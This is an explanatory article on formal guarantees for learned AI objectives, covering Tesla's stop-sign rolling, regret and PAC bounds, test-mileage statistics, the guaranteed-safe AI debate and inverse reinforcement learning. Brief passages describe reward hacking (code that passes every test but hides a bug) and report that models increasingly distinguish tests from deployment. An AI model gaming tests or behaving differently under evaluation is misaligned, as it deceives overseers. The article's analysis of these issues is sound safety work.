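# Formal guarantees for learned objectives in autonomous driving, healthcare and finance

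## Learned objectives and the meaning of a guarantee

A learned objective is a measure of success that engineers fit to data, such as records of human choices, and then train an AI system to maximise. Developers use learned objectives when nobody can fully specify what the system should do. Driving is a standard example. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the goal as driving "safely and comfortably" and concede that they do not know how to express it fully as a formula. A formal guarantee is a theorem about such a system. It proves that, under stated assumptions, a quantity such as the failure rate or the distance from the best possible performance stays within a stated limit. Whether a car, hospital or bank should rely on a learned objective without such a theorem depends a good deal on what the theorems cover, which is often less than an outsider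 would expect.

### A car that rolls through stop signs

In August 2023 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, livestreamed a drive in a Model S running version 12 of the company's Full Self-Driving software. Version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of hand-written control code. Version 12 had almost none and relied on a neural network trained on video from Tesla cars on the road. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes the car slowing at one stop sign and crossing the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team and was in the car with Musk, said that Tesla's data showed only 0.5 percent of human drivers come to a full stop.

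The law requires a full stop at stop signs, but people mostly do not make one. A system that learns to imitate people will learn that too, so in a sense nothing had malfunctioned. Musk said regulators had insisted that Tesla train the system specially to obey stop signs.

### From intent to behaviour

Several steps separate what people want from what the car does. The intent is what the people responsible for the system want it to achieve and avoid, whether or not anyone has written it down. They collect data that should reflect the intent and turn the data into an objective, which is a score. A training algorithm then searches for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that earns a high score. Finally, the car follows the policy on real roads, which produces its behaviour. Errors can enter at each step.

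The gap between intent and data is data error, meaning that the records show something other than what people wanted. Tesla knew of this risk. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, quoted at length on Philip Greenspun's blog (2023), human labellers graded clips of customers' driving so that the network would learn only from the good ones. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". This grading removes bad driving, but a gentle roll through an empty crossing may well pass, since few passengers would mark a driver down for it. Not everyone considers the roll an error. *Learning from Human Naturalistic Driving Behavior at Stop Signs for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that many drivers measured in Los Angeles made these "California rolls", and suggests that autonomous cars could use such data to drive more as people do, partly to avoid rear-end crashes. Inferring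 intent from such ambiguous behaviour is itself a problem.

Fitting an objective to data introduces error. Some of this error is statistical, because a small sample gives only a rough estimate of a score. Some would remain even with unlimited data. For example, imitation training typically rewards a model for giving high probability to the path the human driver took, averaged over all the recorded driving, so a rare hazard has almost no effect on the average.

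Optimisation error arises between the objective and the policy when training stops short of the highest-scoring policy. A strong search can also cause harm, because it may find an unintended way to score well, which researchers call reward hacking. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a model asked to speed up a program. The new version passes every supplied test but has a bug that appears on an input no test covers.

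Distribution shift enters at the last link, from policy to behaviour in use, when situations on the road differ from those in the training data. The Register (2018) reported that a Waymo network trained on the equivalent of 30 million examples handled stop signs and traffic lights properly. It did badly when researchers nudged it off its path or put it close to a collision, possibly because it had never seen those situations in training. Waymo still had problems with unusual situations in November 2026, when it recalled its robotaxis over closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes a robotaxi that tried to drive past a rolling road block, in which a California Highway Patrol car weaves across every lane to hold traffic back. Hogan recalls being confused by the same manoeuvre when new to the state, and slowing down.

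A guarantee about one link does not establish the others. If somebody proved that Tesla's network stops at signs as often as human drivers do, to within a tenth of a percentage point, then on Elluswamy's figure they would have proved that the car almost never stops. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make the general point that a system can break an important requirement even when estimation and optimisation are both perfect, if the score barely penalises the breach or the data barely include the situations where it matters. They allow one exception, for proving a precisely stated theorem when a sound proof checker decides success. The score then matches the intent because a valid proof is exactly what people wanted, but no such checker exists for driving.

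### Hand-written, learned and mixed objectives

Tesla had shipped a rolling stop once before, in October 2020, in software whose programmers had written the manoeuvre by hand. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the car went through a crossing without halting if seven conditions held. The driver had to have switched the feature on, the car had to be moving below 5.6 miles per hour, and visibility had to be sufficient. The crossing had to have stop signs on every approach and no road with a limit above 30 miles per hour. The software also had to detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby. After two meetings with the regulator in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature with a software update. Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University,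 told reporters that this was not an honest engineering mistake, because Tesla had broken traffic law on purpose (Malay Mail, 2022).

Strictly speaking, that code was a hand-written piece of the policy, because the programmers stated the action directly. With a hand-written objective, an engineer writes down the score, such as minus 100 for a collision and minus 1 for each minute of travel, and training finds the actions. A regulator can read either text, dispute it line by line and order it changed. A learned objective is a formula fitted to demonstrations, preferences or outcome records, with no such text to read or dispute. To change the car's conduct at stop signs, Tesla had to change the training.

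Many real systems combine hand-written and learned objectives. Waymo (2018) found that imitating a large number of expert demonstrations was not enough, so its engineers added penalties for things like collisions and leaving the road, and also trained on simulated bad driving. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a more systematic approach. People start with a loose aim such as "drive safely" and ask why it matters until they reach something basic, such as minimising collisions. They then choose a measurable stand-in, here peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Data enter only in the final step, when people answer "would you rather" questions about pairs of invented trips and an algorithm uses the answers to narrow down the weight of each term.

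The method guarantees that the number of questions grows only in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of terms and κ rises with the precision the designer demands. This guarantee covers only the weights. Much depends on Shi and Knox's assumption that some set of measurable quantities captures each basic aim. For example, a car can knock over a cyclist without much jerk, and perfectly fitted weights would not reveal this problem.

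### Reward, policy, return and regret

A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action, and a policy picks the action. The return is the sum of the rewards that a policy collects over a run, or the average of that sum when chance plays a part. Many researchers also multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, which the example here leaves out. Regret is the best achievable return minus the policy's return, both measured under the true reward, which is the reward function that would express the intent exactly.

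Suppose a car passes ten stop signs on a trip and can either stop fully or roll through each one. The driver can see the crossing clearly at nine of them, but a parked van blocks the view at the other. The true reward follows the law and heavily penalizes a roll past the van. Engineers have fitted the learned reward to human drivers, who roll when they can see the crossing and stop when they cannot.

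| Situation | Action | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view (9 signs) | Full stop | 1 | 0 |
| Clear view (9 signs) | Roll | 0 | 1 |
| Blocked view (1 sign) | Full stop | 1 | 1 |
| Blocked view (1 sign) | Roll | −10 | 0 |

Two situations and two actions give four policies. Scaled regret is regret divided by the gap between the best and worst true returns, which here is 10 − (−10) = 20.

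| Policy | True return | Regret | Scaled regret | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 9 + 1 = 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Roll if clear, stop if blocked | 0 + 1 = 1 | 9 | 0.45 | 9 + 1 = 10 |
| Stop if clear, roll if blocked | 9 − 10 = −1 | 11 | 0.55 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Always roll | 0 − 10 = −10 | 20 | 1 | 9 + 0 = 9 |

Perfect training on the learned reward produces the human habit, with a scaled regret of 0.45. Slightly imperfect training could be far worse. "Always roll" earns 9 out of a possible 10 under the learned reward, so an engineer watching that score would think the policy nearly optimal, when it is actually the worst possible policy. The learned reward ranks the two actions at the blocked crossing correctly, but it puts the difference between them at 1 when the true difference is 11.

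All of this depends on the true reward, which nobody knows in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) starts from the premise that developers must therefore train on an approximation. Someone who thinks a careful roll is harmless would write a 1 in the second row of the first table, and the human habit would then have no regret. Researchers can calculate regret exactly only in artificial settings where they wrote the true reward themselves. In one such test, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) made three altered versions of a known reward, each adding a bonus to only three state-action transitions. The best policies for the altered rewards fell at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of true return. The experimenters chose the bonuses to cause this, so the result shows that a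 small error can do such damage but not how often it will.

Definitions of regret also vary. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages the shortfall in return over starting situations and leaves it unscaled, so interpreting a regret of 9 requires knowing the range of possible returns.

### Within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ

Theorems about learning typically guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ (delta), the error is at most ε (epsilon). Researchers call this framework "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. "Probably" refers to δ, the accepted chance of a larger error, and "approximately" refers to ε, the accepted error.

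A bent coin shows how the two work. Nobody knows its chance of heads, so someone tosses it n times and reports the share of heads. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this share misses the true value by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating a coin's bias to within 0.05 with probability at least 95 percent (ε = 0.05, δ = 0.05) takes 738 tosses. Cutting δ to 0.001 raises that only to 1,521, but cutting ε to 0.01 while keeping δ at 0.05 raises it to 18,445. Greater precision therefore takes far more data than greater confidence, which matters a great deal when the event of interest is a rare crash.

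The 95 percent describes the procedure's reliability over many uses. If many people each tossed the coin 738 times, at most about one in twenty would report a share that was off by more than 0.05, and none of them could tell from their own tosses whether theirs was. The calculation also assumes that the tosses are independent and all use the same coin. If someone swaps the coin afterwards, the estimate still describes the old one.

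### Test statistics, learning guarantees and formal verification

The coin calculation also applies to testing. If a car halts fully at 701 of 738 stop signs drawn at random from the streets where it operates, its true rate of full stops is between 90 and 100 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This result is a test statistic. It applies to one finished system, so the tester has to start again after a software update. The tester need not know how the system works inside, but the result assumes that the test cases resemble those in use, that nobody tuned the car on them, and that halting is the right thing to count.

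A learning guarantee is a theorem about the training procedure, proved before anyone knows which policy training will produce. It is harder to prove than a guarantee for one fixed policy, because training picks the policy that scored best, and that policy may have scored well by luck. If you toss a thousand fair coins ten times each, on average about one of them will come up heads every time. A theorem about learning therefore has to hold for all the candidates at once. With a million candidate policies, the 2 in the formula becomes 2 million, and the requirement rises from 738 examples to 3,501. With probability at least 95 percent, all million estimates are then within 0.05 of their true values, and the policy with the best estimate is within 0.10 of the true best. Neural networks have too many candidates to count, so theorists replace the million with a measure of the class's complexity.

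The theorem assumes that training examples and future cases come from the same source, and "best" means best under the score that the engineers chose. Some newer theorems bound regret under the true reward, but they need further assumptions. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), for instance, defines regret with a penalty for departing from the original model, and bounds it by β/2 × C × V. A larger β means a lighter penalty. V measures how far the corrected stand-in reward is from the true one on the cases where the developers checked it. C is a coverage factor, which grows when those cases poorly represent what the trained model produces. The bound requires the true reward to belong to a family of rewards that the developers specified beforehand, so a person still has to judge whether that family includes the intended objective.

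Formal verification proves mathematically, without sampling, that a system as modelled can never violate a stated property. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), working at the driving-technology company Mobileye, asked what minimal requirements every self-driving car must satisfy and how to verify them. The first of their model's five rules, as explained in CTech's *Mobileye's Mathematical Approach is the Key to the Autonomous Vehicle Revolution*, is not to hit the car in front. The rule assumes the worst case, in which that car brakes abruptly, and derives a distance at which the car behind can still stop.

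In a simplified version, both cars travel at 20 metres per second. The front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres. The rear car takes one second to respond, covering 20 metres, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, which takes another 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres. The rear car is never the slower of the two, so the gap only shrinks, and any starting gap above 20 + 50 − 25 = 45 metres prevents a collision. This holds for every pair of cars that fits the description, so the guarantee has no failure probability δ. The proof is still correct on a wet road, but its braking assumption may not hold there. If the rear car manages only 3 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of about 62 metres, and a car that keeps the proven distance can still crash.

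Proofs of this kind are much easier to obtain for a short rule than for a large neural network. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, argued that nobody can guarantee that a fully neural driver will avoid lapses of judgement, and that learned parts belong inside a carefully engineered system. The article appeared on the website of Mobileye, which had a commercial interest in the answer, though the technical point does not depend on that. In such a car, a learned planner might propose each movement while a verified rule blocks any that would bring the car too close to the vehicle ahead. The proof would then cover rear-end collisions, under the assumed braking figures, but preventing the car from rolling through stop signs would require a separate rule.

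## The argument that high stakes call for proof

A car that keeps a provably safe distance may still roll through stop signs, so anyone who insists on such proofs owes a reason. The usual argument has four premises:

1. People cannot fully write down what they want from a system that drives, treats patients or lends money, so engineers fit its objective to data.
2. Errors in that objective can cause grave harm that nobody can undo.
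3. Testing cannot show that such errors are rare enough.
4. A proof can.

The conclusion is that nobody should use a learned objective in a high-stakes setting without a proof.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, defend a slightly softer version of this argument in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They point out that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices face exceptionally strict safety certification, and they want developers of equally dangerous AI to meet the same standard. They think that tests alone are not enough, but they would accept a safety case that combines experiments with theory, as long as it yields a number that others can check.

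### Writing down what matters

A proof against disaster needs to cover only the part of the intent whose breach would be disastrous, and people can sometimes write that part down in a line. For example, engineers have no formula for what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "the car never touches a person" is fairly easy to state precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues make this point about driving systems as a whole, and they suggest other short rules, such as requiring that a DNA synthesiser provably cannot make certain pathogens.

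Short rules work best when the harm is a clearly defined physical event. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to formalise, because whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about the edge cases. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a medical diagnosis agent whose specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, which restates the goal without making it easier to check. A measurable proxy might be easier to check, but theorists have proved that training on a proxy can lower the true reward unless strong conditions hold.

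A different objection is that learning does not solve the problem either. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that there is no single stable intent for a system to learn. People disagree about what the target should be, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want, and the target changes over time. AI systems may themselves change it. If robotaxis rolled through empty crossings for ten years, people might come to see this as normal driving, and it would then score well on an objective fitted to their judgements. Großmann also warns that unless people fix the intent in advance, they can call almost any bad outcome "unintended" afterwards. He discusses one reply, which is to align systems with principles produced by a fair process. He thinks this is more plausible than seeking the one correct set of values, but that people would then have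 to agree on what makes a process fair.

This makes the first premise awkward for people who rely on it. A theorem has to be about something written down, so if no part of the intent could be put into words or symbols, nobody could prove that a system respects it. It seems that some parts, such as avoiding collisions, can be written down, while others, such as driving considerately, have to be learned. Proof is then easiest for the parts that least need learning.

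### Grave harm, and the harm of waiting

The serious objection to requiring proof that a driving policy is safe is that waiting for the proof kills people, as a bad policy can. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, puts road deaths in the United States in 2013 at 32,719 and cites an official estimate that human error causes more than 90 percent of crashes. If a car is safer than a human driver but regulators keep it off the road for lack of proof, some people will die who could have lived. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes both releasing the cars early and waiting as gambles. Cars that reach the road early might improve faster and save more lives overall, but a crash by a car that was not ready might provoke enough anger to stop the industry.

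The usual reply is that a flaw in a driving policy is in every car that runs it, whereas one person's bad habit stays with that person. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. If one policy drove all of them and had a flaw that added 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about 3,000 more people would die each year. Großmann argues more generally that even a very small failure rate produces many failures when people use an AI system millions of times.

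Neither side of this exchange shows that proof is necessary. The stakes determine how rare a failure has to be, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could set the limit openly, as a maximum yearly frequency for harms of each size. The limit would differ between fields because a death is irreversible, whereas a bank can often reverse a wrongly refused loan. Whether testing can show that a system meets such a limit is a statistical question.

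### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance of a death in any one mile was F = 0.0000000109. A car with that failure rate would get through n miles without a death with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no worse than F, a tester needs a clean record so long that a car as bad as F would achieve it only 5 percent of the time:

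(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 275 million miles.

Dividing 3 by the failure rate per mile gives roughly the number of failure-free miles needed for 95% confidence, because ln(0.05) is about −3. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. The fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance. When they wrote, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

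The calculation favors the car by assuming that nobody dies during the test. With one death, the test would need about 435 million miles. Passing it would show only that the car is probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also worked out how much driving it would take to answer harder questions, and did the same for injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths. The years in this table are for the same imaginary fleet of 100 cars.

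| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, given no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The car's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
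| The car is 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The bottom row is for a test that must also have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The test takes longer the closer the car is to human performance. For an improvement of 5 percent, it requires 215 billion miles, which would take nearly 10,000 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish a car's safety before release through test driving alone. They recommended adding simulation, mathematical modelling and pilot studies, together with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

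### Fleets, trials and software updates

These numbers are daunting largely because they assume a fleet of only 100 cars. A fleet of 10,000, with each car driving just as much, would cover 275 million miles in about 46 days and 11 billion miles in a little over five years. Robotaxi companies now run fleets far larger than Google's was in 2016, so the calculation gives them a reachable target. The evidence still arrives late, because people in and around the cars bear the risk while the miles add up. Injuries give an earlier signal, since a few million miles without one are enough to show that the cars match the human rate. However, inferring from this that deaths will be rare requires assuming that the cars' crashes have the same mix of mild and severe as human crashes.

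Randomised trials weaken the premise further. A hospital can randomly assign patients to an AI system or to standard care and compare the results. Researchers don't need a complete statement of the intent, because they measure outcomes that patients care about, such as survival. Bad outcomes are also much more common per patient than road deaths are per mile. Suppose 10 percent of patients have complications under standard care and 8 percent would have them with the AI system. A trial with about 3,200 patients in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

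Trials are weaker at detecting rare harms. If the system made a fatal mistake with one patient in 5,000, there would be a better than even chance that it made no such mistake among the 3,200 patients in its group. Among a million later patients, it would kill about 200. The system might still be better than standard care on average, so how much this matters depends on whether people want better average outcomes or want to avoid that particular mistake.

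Software updates partly restore the premise. Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in system reliability, points out that the RAND inference assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes (post to a safety engineers' mailing list, quoted in Jones 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). If the fleet of 10,000 cars receives new software every month, it covers about 180 million miles between updates, so no version reaches 275 million. Miles driven on the old version are still some evidence when an update is small, but they have to be combined with an argument that the new version is no worse, and more miles on the old version cannot show that. The surroundings can also change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

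If a camera and a lidar (a laser sensor) each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and they fail independently, both will miss the same person only once in 100 million encounters. Testers can then check each sensor's failure rate separately, which takes far fewer tests than checking the much smaller joint rate. But independence is a strong assumption, because heavy fog could blind both sensors at once.

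Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report* that general-purpose AI models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous capability might not show up until after release. This matters more for a chatbot that gives medical advice than for a car's braking system.

So testing can do much more than the argument implies, at least for frequent harms and systems that rarely change, but it remains weak for rare harms in systems that change often.

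### What undecidability rules out

One objection to the fourth premise would be decisive if it worked. It rests on a proof that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program meets a given requirement. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies this result to AI.

The preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) sets out the argument that there can be no perfect verifier, a program that reads the code of any AI system and correctly reports whether it always meets the requirement. If such a verifier existed, someone could write a system that runs a copy of it on the system's own code. The system would produce a forbidden output if the verifier reported that it met the requirement, and behave perfectly if the verifier reported that it did not,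 so the verdict would be wrong either way. Alan Turing used this kind of argument to show that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends his result to any property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack.

The proof assumes a verifier that must handle every program, including programs built to defeat it, so it does not show that a particular car's controller is unprovable. Melo and colleagues stress that engineers can combine components with proven properties in ways that preserve those properties, producing an unlimited supply of provable systems. They conclude that developers should build in the guarantee from the start rather than try to certify whatever training produces.

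An ordinary neural network always finishes after a fixed number of steps, so in principle someone could check every input. A laptop could check all 65,536 possible inputs to a controller that reads two 8-bit sensors, but a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2 to the power of 80,000 possible values, which is far too many. Cleverer methods check whole regions of inputs together, but Großmann notes that verifying even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Worst cases may be rare in practice, so this result too leaves room for proofs about particular networks.

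Melo and colleagues also describe a less demanding approach, which filters the network's outputs without changing the network. A judge program checks each output and replaces any that fail with a default that passes. The combined system then meets the requirement by construction, whatever the network does. This only works if someone can write the judge, which Melo and colleagues call the main practical difficulty, and if there is a safe default. A safe default is harder to find for a car on a motorway, which can't just switch off, than for a chatbot, which can decline to answer. The filter also checks outputs one at a time, so a system that sets a patient's medication every hour could pass on every dose and still give too much over a week.

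### What a proof takes for granted

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a guarantee as having three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

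Mobileye's braking rule is a small example of the three parts. Its world model is the assumed braking strengths and one-second response, its specification is that the two cars never touch, and its verifier is the few lines of algebra that gave a gap of 45 metres. The proof also assumes that the car measures the gap correctly. If its sensor reads 2 metres too long, a measured gap of 45 metres is really 43, and the car can crash without breaking the rule. An engineer can raise the requirement to 47 metres, but the proof then depends on the sensor never being wrong by more than 2 metres, which only measurement can support.

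Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much such errors can weaken a guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one-second steps and an ε of one in a million, the guaranteed probability is 99.6 percent for an hour of driving but below 3 percent for 1,000 hours.

For a guarantee to be as good as the human death rate, ε would have to be about one in 13 billion. Establishing that only by watching cars drive would take about 275 million miles without a single departure from the model, the same distance that already made testing look hopeless.

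The best reason to want a proof is probably that it replaces a question about a rare event, a crash, with questions about common ones, such as braking and sensor error. A fleet can collect a lot of evidence about these in a few days. Most departures from the model a proof relies on do not kill anyone. For example, a car in front that brakes slightly harder than expected does no harm if the gap has some margin. Extremes such as black ice still need attention.

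### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024), Andrew Dickson argues that this programme promises too much, because mathematicians prove things about symbols and nobody has a symbolic description of the physical world that is good enough to support strong guarantees. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that bugs in the lander's own software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk in Mars missions, so perfect verification would leave the other 80 percent unchanged.

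Dickson's objection is stronger for medicine than for driving. The diagnosis agent that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch needs a model of the human body. In 2022, he notes, a leading simulation of a single very simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He also asks how the owner of a machine could know that it matches the one in the proof, down to the wiring. The problem is worse for an online chatbot, because the user cannot inspect it at all.

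Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model must be sound but need not be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without predicting the exact temperature. In medicine, if a 500-milligram dose spreads through at least 20 litres of fluid in a patient who had none of the drug before, the concentration cannot exceed 25 milligrams per litre. This bound can be calculated without simulating the patient's cells. The assumption about 20 litres could fail for a small child, and no similar bound shows that the drug will cure the patient.

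Soundness makes a system less useful, because a cautious model allows for many things that never happen. Suppose a car's model allows a pedestrian to step out 5 metres ahead from behind any parked vehicle. With the same response time and brakes as before, the car could pass parked vehicles at no more than about 3.5 metres per second, or 12 kilometres per hour, and passengers would soon stop using it. Assuming that pedestrians are more careful would allow a reasonable speed, but the proof would no longer cover those who break the assumption, such as a child who runs out.

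Ammann also thinks Dickson presents a false choice between certainty and mere estimates, since a verifier can prove that the chance of failure is below, say, 1 percent. Such a bound may need to cover only a few moments. In one design, an untrusted controller drives while a simple, trusted one stands by, and the verifier checks only that the trusted controller could recover from wherever the car will be a couple of steps later. A monitor compares events with the world model and hands control to the trusted controller when they diverge.

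Dickson expects verification to help make cars safer, but doubts that it will guarantee they won't crash. Both sides accept that a proof concerns a model. They disagree over whether people can soon build sound and useful models of open, messy settings. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software, but thinks that developers who built only that would lose out to those who build generally capable AI.

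### The programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In April 2025, nine teams were starting work on quantitative guarantees for fields such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford project was on power grids, whose operators had not adopted a promising learning method for coordinating batteries, heat pumps and electric cars because it lacked safety guarantees.

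The programme then changed direction. In a November interview, ARIA (2025) explained that it had called off the selection for its machine-learning strand and widened its work on tools from a narrow focus on controlling physical systems to include areas such as software and hardware verification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now describes the focus as a broad toolkit for mathematical assurance, with cybersecurity as the main demonstration, and reports that Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* sets out the revised plan, in which fleets of AI agents would produce formally verified work much faster than people can. ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI, not to the critics, but the programme has moved towards software, where their objections are weakest.

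Other funders are still pursuing guarantees for learned systems. Daigle (2026) reports in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* that the US military's research agency has invited proposals for AI that tightly combines machine learning with automated proof, because it thinks today's combinations of the two offer weak assurance.

Proofs about software are getting easier to produce. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* describes a four-week project in which AI agents proved several security properties of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app. The agents found no new flaws, and when the researchers gave them older versions with known flaws, the proofs failed, as they should have. People still supplied input and review at key stages, and the work covered only parts of the protocol, not the whole app. A protocol is also unusually well suited to proof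 because its designers have already written down exactly what it does, whereas nobody has such a description of a busy street or a sick patient.

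## Inferring the intended objective from human behaviour

Nobody can write down everything a good driver is trying to do, but a fleet of cars can record millions of hours of human driving. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour in such records. Preference learning asks people to choose between options and fits a reward function to their answers. Theorists have worked out fairly exactly how much these methods can reveal about what people want.

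### Two ways to learn a reward

Reinforcement learning ordinarily starts with a reward function and searches for the policy with the highest return. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) reversed the problem and asked which reward function would explain an observed policy, assuming that policy is optimal. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they hoped to model how people and animals learn and to give artificial agents a goal, since a reward function is often a much shorter description of a task than a policy. In driving, for example, the reward function could be "get there quickly without hitting anything", while the policy would have to specify what to do at every junction.

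In one common version, engineers choose features that the reward may depend on, such as travel time and hard braking, and give each a starting weight. An algorithm finds a policy that scores well under those weights, with some randomness to allow for human inconsistency. It then counts how often each feature occurs in the policy's driving and in the human records. If people brake hard twice in 100 kilometres and the policy does so five times, the algorithm raises the penalty for hard braking and searches again. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, gives each correction as the human count minus the policy's count, so the corrections stop when the two agree.

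Preference learning uses comparisons instead. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, set out the usual method. A person looks at two short clips of behaviour, A and B, and picks one. The method assumes that

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A)),

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards in the clips. If the totals are 3 and 1, the person picks A about 88 percent of the time. The algorithm adjusts the reward function until the choices that people actually made are as probable as possible under this formula.

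### Why behaviour does not fix the objective

If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so the zero reward is always a possible solution, whatever the expert does, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Any other constant reward works equally well if every trip has the same number of steps. Ng and Russell proposed preferring a reward under which the expert beats every alternative by a clear margin. This excludes constant rewards, but the reward it selects may still not be the one the expert is following.

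Some ambiguities in the reward are harder to spot. If every place on a map is given a height, and the car's reward rises by a fixed amount for each metre it climbs and falls by the same amount for each metre it descends, every route between two places gains the same extra reward. The best route therefore stays the same. Theorists call such a height a potential. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem that an expert's behaviour identifies the reward only up to a potential, under a standard model of slightly random choice. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behaviour also does not determine the reward in situations the expert never reaches.

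These unvisited situations can matter a great deal. Suppose a driver stops at every red light, and nobody knows whether she wants to avoid crashes or fines. In her home city every junction has both crossing traffic and a camera. Waiting lowers her reward by 1 unit, while running the light lowers it by 20 on average, whether she cares about crashes or fines. She waits in either case, so more recordings from her city would not help determine which she cares about. The two explanations predict different behaviour elsewhere, such as at a junction with a camera but no crossing traffic.

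| Junction | Best action to avoid crashes | Best action to avoid fines |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing traffic and a camera | Wait (−1 against −20) | Wait (−1 against −20) |
| Crossing traffic, no camera | Wait (−1 against −20) | Run (0 against −1) |
| Empty road and a camera | Run (0 against −1) | Wait (−1 against −20) |

If the intended objective is to avoid crashes but the algorithm infers that it is to avoid fines, the car's regret is zero in the home city. In a town without cameras, the car runs every busy red light, with a regret of 19 each time.

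Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort methods for handling multiple rewards that fit the same behaviour into three groups. Best-case methods pick any reward that fits, which may be the wrong one. Worst-case methods pick the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Average-case methods pick the policy with the lowest average regret over the candidate rewards. At the busy junction without a camera, waiting has a regret of 0 if the driver cares about crashes and 1 if she cares about fines, while running has a regret of 19 if she cares about crashes and 0 if she cares about fines. Waiting is therefore better on both the worst case (1 against 19) and the average (0.5 against 9.5).

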